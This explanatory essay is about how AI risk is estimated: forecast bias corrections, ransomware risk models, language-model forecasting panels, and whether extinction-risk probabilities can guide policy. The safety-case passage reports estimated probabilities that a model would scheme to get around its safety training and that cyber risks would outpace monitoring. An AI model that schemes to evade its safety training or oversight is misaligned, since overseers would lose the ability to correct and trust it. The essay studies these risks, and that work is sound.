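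The same set of estimates could therefore contain both errors. A forecaster who has spent years imagining an AI disaster may overstate the risk because the disaster has become too easy to picture. One who relies on base rates may put the risk near zero because history contains no such disaster. Lowering both estimates would reduce the first forecaster's error but increase the second's, and nobody can yet measure which error is larger.

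### Working out a correction

A common way to correct for longshot bias is to multiply the log-odds of a price by a factor, as in extremizing. For example, a price of 2 cents implies odds of 1 to 49, whose logarithm is −3.89. Multiplying by a factor of 1.2 gives −4.67, or odds of about 1 to 107, which is a probability of 0.93%. The same factor turns 0.1% into 0.025%. The correction roughly halves the first estimate and divides the second by four, because it shrinks smaller probabilities by a larger proportion.

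Multiplying the log-odds of the XPT forecasts by 1.2 would lower the experts' estimate of AI extinction risk from 3% to 1.5% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.13%. The correction is meant to remove a bias the two groups share, but it would make their disagreement look larger, with the experts' estimate 12 times the superforecasters' instead of eight.

The choice of factor matters a lot. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted such factors to Kalshi trades by subject and time left. They ranged from 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour to 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month before closing. The table uses the factors for trades more than a month before closing and omits the second number in Le's full formula, which shifts all the log-odds up or down.

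| Subject | Factor | 2% becomes | 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 0.93% | 0.025% |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 0.50% | 0.0083% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 0.48% | 0.0078% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.12% | 0.00065% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.11% | 0.00060% |

The corrected versions of 2% differ by a factor of about 20, and those of 0.1% by more than 200. Someone could therefore choose a low estimate of AI risk by treating AI as politics, or a high one by treating it as entertainment. Le's checks don't support either choice. When he tried to predict one subject's factors from those of the other subjects, the predictions were poor. Factors also varied within politics, from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts about the Trump administration.

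Le also excluded prices below 5 cents, where a one-cent change greatly shifts the log-odds. Both 2% and 0.1% lie outside the range he used, so every corrected figure in the table assumes that the pattern continues where he didn't measure it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results give some reason to doubt that it does. On Polymarket, contracts below 5 cents lost only 0.5% on average with each contract weighted equally, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

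Sports and elections also produce a steady supply of outcomes. About 41% of the resolved sports contracts in Le's data and 40% of the political ones resolved as yes, so an analyst can measure how far off prices were and in which direction. AI extinction has no such record, so anyone applying an election-based correction factor would have to assume that people misjudge an unprecedented catastrophe in the same way as a Senate race.

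A factor fitted to prices also can't simply be applied to stated forecasts. In IARPA's tournament, outcomes rated at 5% happened about 10% of the time, so correcting those forecasts would take a factor of about 0.75. That factor would raise an estimate of 2% to about 5%, while Le's factor for long-range political contracts would lower it to 0.12%.

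## Can estimates of specific harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, be tested?

An estimate of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on several smaller estimates, some of which can be tested against outcomes within months. People already count ransom payments and measure how often AI models solve hacking tasks. Nobody has measured how many more criminals would attack hospitals if a model could write the software for them. Risk models separate these quantities, making it easier to see which parts of an estimate are supported by evidence.

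Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Some researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of methods attackers use, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

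### A four-step attack

The example below concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures for attackers, attempts and payments without AI are the starting values Murray and colleagues gave their experts, as reprinted in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). The other numbers are invented. Each step's probability is the chance that it works if all the earlier steps worked.

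| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 300 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Step 2: spread to other machines | 50% | 60% |
| Step 3: avoid detection | 40% | 50% |
| Step 4: lock the files | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Average ransom per success (30% of victims pay $550,000) | $165,000 | $165,000 |
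| Expected ransoms per year | $10.6 million | $60.1 million |

AI raises the probability of success at each step by only 10 percentage points, but this makes the whole attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed. With 50% more attackers, each making 50% more attempts, expected ransoms rise 5.7-fold.

Errors multiply in the same way. If all four probabilities in the last column are too high by a fifth, the chance of success is too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. The damage estimate can be even further off. If a modeler knows attackers, attempts, success and damage each to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is accurate to within about a factor of nine. But if the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the modeler overrates AI in general, the product can be wrong by a factor of 81.

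Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the modeler treats linked steps as independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and 0.5⁴ is about 6%. But the skilled half complete all four steps 66% of the time and the rest almost never do, so the true overall rate is about 33%. Nearly all the attackers who reach step 4 are skilled, so the right probability for that step is about 90%. Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded, which solves the problem only if the experts also consider what kind of attacker would have got that far.

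An estimate will be too low if it leaves out one of the ways a step can happen. If a phishing email has a 20% chance of getting an attacker in and a stolen password independently has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 44%.

### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues could draw on police reports, case studies and data from security companies for the years before attackers made much use of AI. They had no such records for attacks with more capable AI, so they asked experts to infer its effect from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert looks at one task, assumes that attackers have an AI model that can solve it and every easier task, and estimates each factor in the risk model.

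Nine of the 43 experts approached for the study took part, and they assessed only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. Even for this one scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and reasons for each estimate. A computer then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

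The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on the number of attackers or the size of losses, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every task.

Panels of language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both experts and models assessed, the models' probabilities were on average within 6% of the experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that were each 70% too low would give a result too low by a factor of 37. The experts' estimate of the rise in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the models'.

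In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it lowered it, partly because of how the method handles uncertainty. For quantities such as losses, it calculates the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

If the most likely loss is $10 million and the range is $5 million to $100 million, the mean loss is $24 million. Narrowing the range to $5–20 million lowers the mean to $11 million, although the most likely loss stays the same. The language models often gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than the ranges they were given for attacks without it, so expected damage could fall even when their answers included no benefit to defenders. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

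### The method from nuclear power

Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, works through similar chains of events. But a neural network has no parts with known or modeled failure rates, like the generators, breakers and transformers in a power grid, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these, they write out chains of events that end in harm, reasoning forward from a capability for some and backward from a disaster for others.

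Assessors then place each scenario in one of six levels of severity and in a broad band of likelihood, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that the proposal suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Broad ranges avoid false precision, but multiplying them produces an even broader range. If an assessor can say only that each of the three terms lies between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

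The proposal covers many more kinds of harm than the cyber models do, but in less detail. Its estimates are also harder to check for calibration. When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating a risk. That may be sensible for a safety decision, but the resulting estimates should turn out too high on average, even if the assessors are skilled. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

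### Language models on the panel

Expert panels are too slow and expensive to supply thousands of estimates. An assessment of five US nuclear plants occupied several hundred experts for years. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace human experts in a Delphi study, in which panelists revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had another copy write the summary.

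No one can look up the probability that a ransomware attack succeeds under stated assumptions, so they also tested the panels on a question with known answers. They hid the success rate of one AI agent (a language model with tools for running commands) on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' rates, and asked it to estimate the missing one. They used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, in which agents try to trigger 1,507 known software flaws. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order, with errors in percentage points.

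| Benchmark | Average error | Error from guessing the other agents' mean | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 | 1.6 / 2.8 | 0.156 / 0.158 |
| Cybench | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 | 4.1 / 3.0 | 0.146 / 0.147 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 0.128 / 0.127 |

Both models did far better than the simple guess. BountyBench and Cybench have only 40 tasks each, so even a perfectly calibrated panel could have had calibration errors this large by chance. On CyberGym, a perfectly calibrated panel would almost always have had an error below 0.6 points, so the panels' miscalibration there is real, though small.

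The Brier scores look mediocre beside the calibration errors, but most of each score reflects the tasks. If an agent solves 30% of the tasks, even a panel that says exactly 30% scores 0.21, and an error of 5 points adds only 0.0025. For GPT-5.1 across all three benchmarks, Murphy's split of the score is

0.129 = 0.006 (calibration) − 0.040 (discrimination) + 0.163 (base-rate uncertainty).

Telling strong agents from weak ones improved the panel's scores much more than miscalibration hurt them. These scores cover 36,661 task results but only 73 estimates, and the results for each estimate all come from one agent.

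Most of the panels' skill came from recognizing the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.30 on BountyBench and negative on the other two benchmarks. Describing the benchmark hardly helped, but naming the agents raised the correlations sharply. The panels evidently knew a good deal about which AI models are better than others, which helps in predicting a benchmark score but much less in predicting how often criminals will get past a hospital's defenses.

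The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test used a single round of estimates, so it did not show whether the summaries and revisions that make up a Delphi study improve accuracy.

### Language models against human panels

Lorenz and Fritz compared language models with people on estimates that have no known answer. One set of human answers came from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which two expert panels estimated the chance of successfully developing malware with help from models of increasing ability, starting from 25% without a model. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both closer than that to one of the panels, differing from it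 by 5.0 and 12.8 points. Because the panels disagreed this much, agreement with one of them is weak evidence that a model's estimates are right.

For the ransomware model, language models and people gave similar probabilities but very different quantities. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI that the experts considered. The last row is the product of the two medians, so it is only a rough total.

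| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two language models' estimates of the number of attacks differ 19-fold, even before anyone has estimated a success rate. Their explanations include the same obstacles, such as policing and a limited number of worthwhile victims, but differ on how much those obstacles would hold attackers back. Reading the explanations therefore doesn't show which estimate to believe.

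In another case, the reasons did explain the gap between the human and language-model estimates. The experts' instructions said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated how AI would change the $550,000. Four of the five panelists on each language-model panel started instead from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. A risk model that multiplied this figure by the 30% payment rate would count the rate twice and understate ransoms by 70%. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

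Discussion had made this mistake worse. The only Claude panelist who had read the question as intended saw that its answer of $575,000 was far above the others and lowered it to $275,000. In general, revision reduced the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between models stayed above 4. Five roles played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five, so a panel of several models gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

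### From a benchmark to real damage

Checking an estimate against benchmarks tests only the first step toward harm, which is whether a model can solve a hacking task under test conditions. It doesn't test whether attackers can get the model to help, whether the skill works against a defended network, how many attackers use it, whether defenders notice, or how much victims lose. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests a model's ability to deceive people, although Murray and colleagues found the largest effect from current AI in their phishing scenario.

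Total losses offer a partial test of these later steps. If a model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware losses by ten within a year and reported losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong. But a moderate rise is ambiguous. If AI multiplied expected ransoms by 5.7, as in the example above, while better defenses cut successful attacks by two-thirds, losses would be 1.9 times as high as before. An observer who ignored the defenses would conclude that the model had overestimated AI's effect threefold. Analysts would need to record attempts, successes and payments separately, and find out which attackers had used AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little such data exists so far.

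Forecasters can test some parts of a risk model. For example, a model might predict 300 attempts per attacker next year and a 30% chance of getting into a network. A large security company could compare both predictions with its records. If they prove accurate year after year, forecasters have some reason to trust the model, even though its figure for a rare, very expensive attack remains untested.

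### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all have to hold. Being 95% confident in all seven requires 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in all seven drops to 48%. A full safety case has many more parts, though separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make it less dependent on any single part.

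Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, playing 40 roles, to estimate the probabilities of individual doubts about the argument. The copies revised their answers for up to five rounds, or until the standard deviation fell below 10 points. The panel's estimates were 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, 67% that developers would have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% that a model would scheme to get around its safety training. The answers varied by only 4 to 7 points across ten repeated runs. The method is therefore repeatable but not necessarily accurate, since a model with a fixed misconception would also give steady answers.

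The evidence for the panel's accuracy comes from 100 resolved Metaculus questions, on which it was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd. The crowd had access to later news, because its forecasts were taken when the questions closed, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. But the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the crowd's. Cautious forecasts can be well calibrated and still do little to distinguish events that happen from those that don't, so the comparison also needed a Brier or logarithmic score. The questions concerned general news, and none tested whether a company would obey its own shutdown rules.

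### An epidemic with help from AI

Biological attacks are rarer than cyberattacks, so a model of them has less data to start from. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people would, deliberately or accidentally, cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities.

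One such capability was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but testing indicated that AI had already done it by April 2025. The part of their estimate that could be checked was therefore at least five years too late, which makes the danger nearer than they expected.

Taken literally, the answers imply that the median expert should now say 1.5%. An expert might reasonably hesitate, because someone who expected this capability in the 2030s may also have expected other advances by then. Answering test questions about laboratory work is also only one step toward an epidemic, since an attacker must still obtain materials, do the work and release the result. Even a decade without such an epidemic would be weak evidence about which figure is right. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%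 and 86% if it is 1.5%, so it would favor the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13.

### How well do language models forecast?

If language models are to supply estimates for risk models, their record on ordinary forecasts matters too. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasts of events that have not yet happened. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Extending the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take a year or more. A system built by the company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and programs.

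In these results, the best systems forecast nearly as well as skilled people on questions about news, prices and statistics. Part of that performance can come from reading a crowd's forecast, and Dominus found no ForecastBench entrant that reliably beat the market prices it was given. There is no market price to draw on for the number of criminals who would take up a new hacking tool. Programs also have an advantage in contests that add up scores over many questions, because they can answer every question on the first day and update daily, while most people skip some. A high rank in such a contest therefore reflects answering more questions and updating often as well as good judgment, though those habits are also useful in a forecaster.

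Tests on past events are quicker, but the model may have access to the answers. Its training data may include reports of the event, and a search tool limited to old pages may return an article that someone updated later. In either case, the model could score well without forecasting. Barrett and colleagues guarded against this by using only questions posted after December 1, 2023, when GPT-4o mini's training data had already ended. But they used only questions that had since resolved, which can itself distort a calibration check.

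Lorenz and Fritz had a similar problem, because early Cybench results were public before their two main models finished training. When they asked the models to recall agents' scores with no other information, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, about four and three times the panels' errors. On results published after training ended, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memorized scores therefore explain little of the panels' accuracy.

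The wording of the test may also have leaked information about the scores. Lorenz and Fritz gave the panels short descriptions of the agents, and the description of Claude 4 Opus on Cybench includes the phrase "higher success rate". If the panel saw that phrase when estimating Claude 4 Opus's score, it had a hint that no forecaster of a future model would get. Asking panels to predict the scores of models that no one has tested yet would rule out all of these leaks, and the results would be known within months.

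## Are the estimates reliable enough to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. The two Princeton computer scientists don't mind such forecasts as research or for private use by companies, but they object to using them to justify policies such as restricting the open release of AI models, which would burden people who may not share the fear behind them. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that citing a forecaster's 10% estimate explains very little.

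Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with records of similar events, a theory that both the forecaster and the skeptic accept, or a proven record of accuracy. Astronomers, for example, can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small asteroid impacts to large ones, and can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for human extinction caused by AI and conclude that estimates of its probability are guesses.

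### Testing the premises

People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The XPT results are consistent with the lack of a good reference class. Its two groups agreed closely about asteroids and other natural causes but not about AI, where even the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

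But governments also plan for other events with hardly any precedent. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, makes this point in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting the 2024 US election using only election results from before 1804. Even so, few people would argue that governments should ignore the risk of nuclear war.

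Theory is little better than precedent as a basis for estimating AI risk. Some models estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were sound, we could not infer from it whether people could control such an AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't help either, because nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

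That conclusion is too strong. Their calculation has the two forecasters answer different questions, and the 1% minimum makes no difference on 99% of them. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true chances below 1%, the better one would have a 95% chance of winning under either score after 1,000 to 1,500 questions. A large tournament could ask that many. The questions would still be about other rare events, though, and nobody knows whether skill at forecasting those carries over to forecasting AI extinction.

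### The case for stating a number

The three premises therefore hold up fairly well for extinction. The inference from them to policy is weaker, because a government that ignores the estimates still has to act on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They also write that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. This threshold is also a probability estimate, and it has no better reference class than anyone else's.

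Words leave more room for misunderstanding than numbers do. On January 28, 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Tetlock told a conference at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that people use this phrase for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. According to Hickman, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke, and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. "Distinct possibility" could describe all three estimates, so readers would have missed the rise without the numbers. This is one successful forecast about a familiar kind of event, so it doesn't show that crowds can judge the risk of extinction.

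Numbers also make forecasters accountable, which is one reason prominent experts avoid them. Tetlock said that a high-status forecaster who gives explicit numbers can at best tie with less famous rivals and risks losing status. Hickman would have less trust in people who dismiss AI as hype if its progress has repeatedly surprised them. This is reasonable for claims about progress, but in the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

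Writing numbers down can also expose mistakes, including one in Hickman's example. She imagines a skeptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of later believing one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's estimate, which is ten times the stated total. The skeptic has to change at least one of the three numbers. If the skeptic had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have found the contradiction.

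### How accurate does the number have to be?

Ranking dangers requires the least accuracy. Even if the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction were 80 times too high, the corrected figure would exceed their median for asteroids and other natural causes, although a sixfold overestimate would put it below their median for nuclear weapons. An error that inflates all three estimates by the same factor wouldn't change the order. The college graduates' answers in two formats also suggest that people's rankings are steadier than their numbers.

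Estimates with a large error can also be used to track change over time, provided the error stays the same. If a panel always overstates a risk fivefold, a rise from 1% to 2% still means the risk has doubled. One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for distrust is that a repeat of the XPT might produce different numbers, while Hickman sees following such changes as part of the purpose of forecasting. Which of them is right depends on why the numbers change. A new panel or a reworded question can move the median without any new information about the risk, so an agency that wants to track the risk should ask the same people the same question each time.

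A government choosing between two policies needs to know their effects more than the size of the risk. If licensing AI developers would cut the risk by 10% and safety research would cut it by 20% for the same money, research is the better choice whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. A p(doom) doesn't include the effects of policies. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction would be near zero, but people would still need to deflect the asteroid. The reader added that there is no clear baseline for AI risk without safety work, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

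Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a disaster with and without a licensing law. These are easy to misread because governments may pass strict laws in response to alarming incidents. A forecaster could therefore give a 5% chance of disaster with licensing and 3% without it, while believing that licensing halves the danger. A useful question has to specify that the law passes for reasons unrelated to the danger. Even then, only the forecast for the policy that the government adopts can be checked against what happens.

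Thresholds require the most accuracy, at least for estimates close to the threshold. Suppose a law requires action when a risk exceeds 1%, and estimates may be ten times too high or too low. An estimate then shows whether the risk exceeds 1% only if it is below 0.1% or above 10%, so estimates of 0.38% and 3% are both too close to the threshold to tell.

### A break-even calculation

Cost-benefit analysis creates a threshold of its own. Take a US government that counts only the country's 340 million residents and values each life at $10 million, so that their deaths would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If a measure cuts the probability *p* of extinction by a tenth, it is worth 0.1 × *p* × $3.4 quadrillion. It breaks even when

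*p* = 10 × cost / $3.4 quadrillion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.029% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.29% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 1.5% | No | Yes |
| $20 trillion | 5.9% | No | No |

The eightfold gap between the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and experts matters only for measures costing between $1.3 trillion and $10.2 trillion. If the government assumes that the deaths would come in 40 years and discounts them by 2% a year, the disputed range falls to between $0.6 trillion and $4.6 trillion.

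This agreement depends on both estimates being roughly right. The college graduates' answer of 2% would justify spending up to $6.8 trillion on the measure, but their answer of 1 in 30 million would justify only $11 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies here because a change in a survey question's format could determine whether a government spends trillions.

The assumed effect of the measure is just as uncertain. If it cuts the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, every break-even probability rises tenfold, and the $1 trillion measure is not worth its cost at a 0.38% probability of extinction and barely worth it at 3%. If the measure increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, it is not justified at any probability of extinction.

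The value placed on the loss matters too. Some people count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss so large that even a 1 in 30 million chance of it would justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is valued this way, estimating the probability carefully is pointless, because no plausible estimate would change the decision.

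### What companies and governments do

AI companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

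Most companies use capability thresholds instead. They promise stronger safeguards once a model can do something specified as dangerous. These companies still accept some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much or notice when it rises. Most of the assessors work at SaferAI, an organization that develops numerical risk models, so they were judging companies by a standard they favor. They also graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

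Companies often consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that companies choose different baselines. If each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on the market, and each release adds 10% to the risk, ten releases will multiply the risk by 2.6 even though every company has reported only a small increase.

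Legislators have set numerical thresholds for the size of harms but not for their probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to estimate risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these methods, and researchers haven't agreed on what they are.

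International assessments also rely heavily on words rather than probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed guidance, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. It also notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI has increased the real-world risk from biological weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns, without giving a probability, that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years".

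### Setting a numerical threshold

Some researchers want governments to adopt explicit limits. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to model how an AI system's capabilities, attackers and defenses combine to determine the probability of a given harm. A probability above a set limit would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises involving many groups in choosing the limit and including a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain.

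A margin of safety can lead a regulator to stop systems whose risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000 per company and knows that its estimates may be ten times too low. To be sure of staying within that limit, it has to act on any estimate above 1 in 10,000. It will then stop a system whose risk it correctly estimates at 1 in 5,000, although that is well within the limit.

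A limit on each company's risk also does not cap the total risk, which depends on how many companies there are. If 12 companies each run an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.2% in a year and 11% over ten years. A government that wants to keep the total below 1 in 1,000 a year would have to allow each company only about 1 in 12,000, and lower that further whenever another company entered the market. Few forecasters can tell 1 in 12,000 from 1 in 1,000, so such a limit would depend mainly on how the regulator built its risk model.

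### Ranges instead of single numbers

An official who sees no good reason to choose between 0.38% and 3% can use a range instead of a single number. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. The range can show how weak the evidence is. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who is confident that the risk is 3% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.01% or 6% will both report about 3%, because the second forecaster's best report is the average. But new evidence could change the second forecaster's estimate much more, so a government that relies on that estimate has a stronger reason to pay for research before acting.

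In the break-even example, the range from 0.38% to 3% is enough to approve the $1 trillion measure and reject the $20 trillion one, but not to decide on the $5 trillion one. For that, the official needs a further rule, and each of the usual rules amounts to choosing a single probability.

| Rule | Most it would pay | Equivalent single probability |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the lowest estimate justifies it | $1.3 trillion | 0.38% |
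| Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | $5.7 trillion | 1.7% |
| Act if the highest estimate justifies it | $10.2 trillion | 3% |

Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the most cautious spender in this table, since they want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Any such test depends on where the range of risk estimates ends, and Hickman asks which range they have in mind. Moving the top of the range from the experts' median of 3% to their 75th percentile of 12% would raise the maximum spending under the last rule to $41 trillion. Anyone who can get an extreme estimate included can therefore change the policy.

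Ranges are also harder to score. A forecaster who says "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong, so a scoring system has to penalize width, and the size of that penalty is another judgment. Someone who buys a bet only if it looks worthwhile across her whole range can even turn down a certain profit. Suppose she puts the chance of a billion-dollar AI incident between 10% and 40%. She refuses to pay $20 for a bet that pays $100 if the incident happens, because it may be worth only $10. She also refuses to pay $70 for a bet that pays $100 if it doesn't happen, because that may be worth only $60. Buying both bets would cost $90 and pay $100 whether or not the incident happens.

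A range of risk estimates is most useful for measures inexpensive enough to be justified even at its lower end. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and the tracking of AI progress among these measures. They also propose agreeing in advance on which developments call for a review, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They don't want these developments to trigger policies automatically, because it is hard to judge beforehand how significant each development will be.

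More burdensome precautions are harder to judge even with a good range, because some of their harms are never visible. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature regulation could favor large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. An official who leaves out those harms will set the break-even probability too low, however carefully forecasters have estimated the risk.
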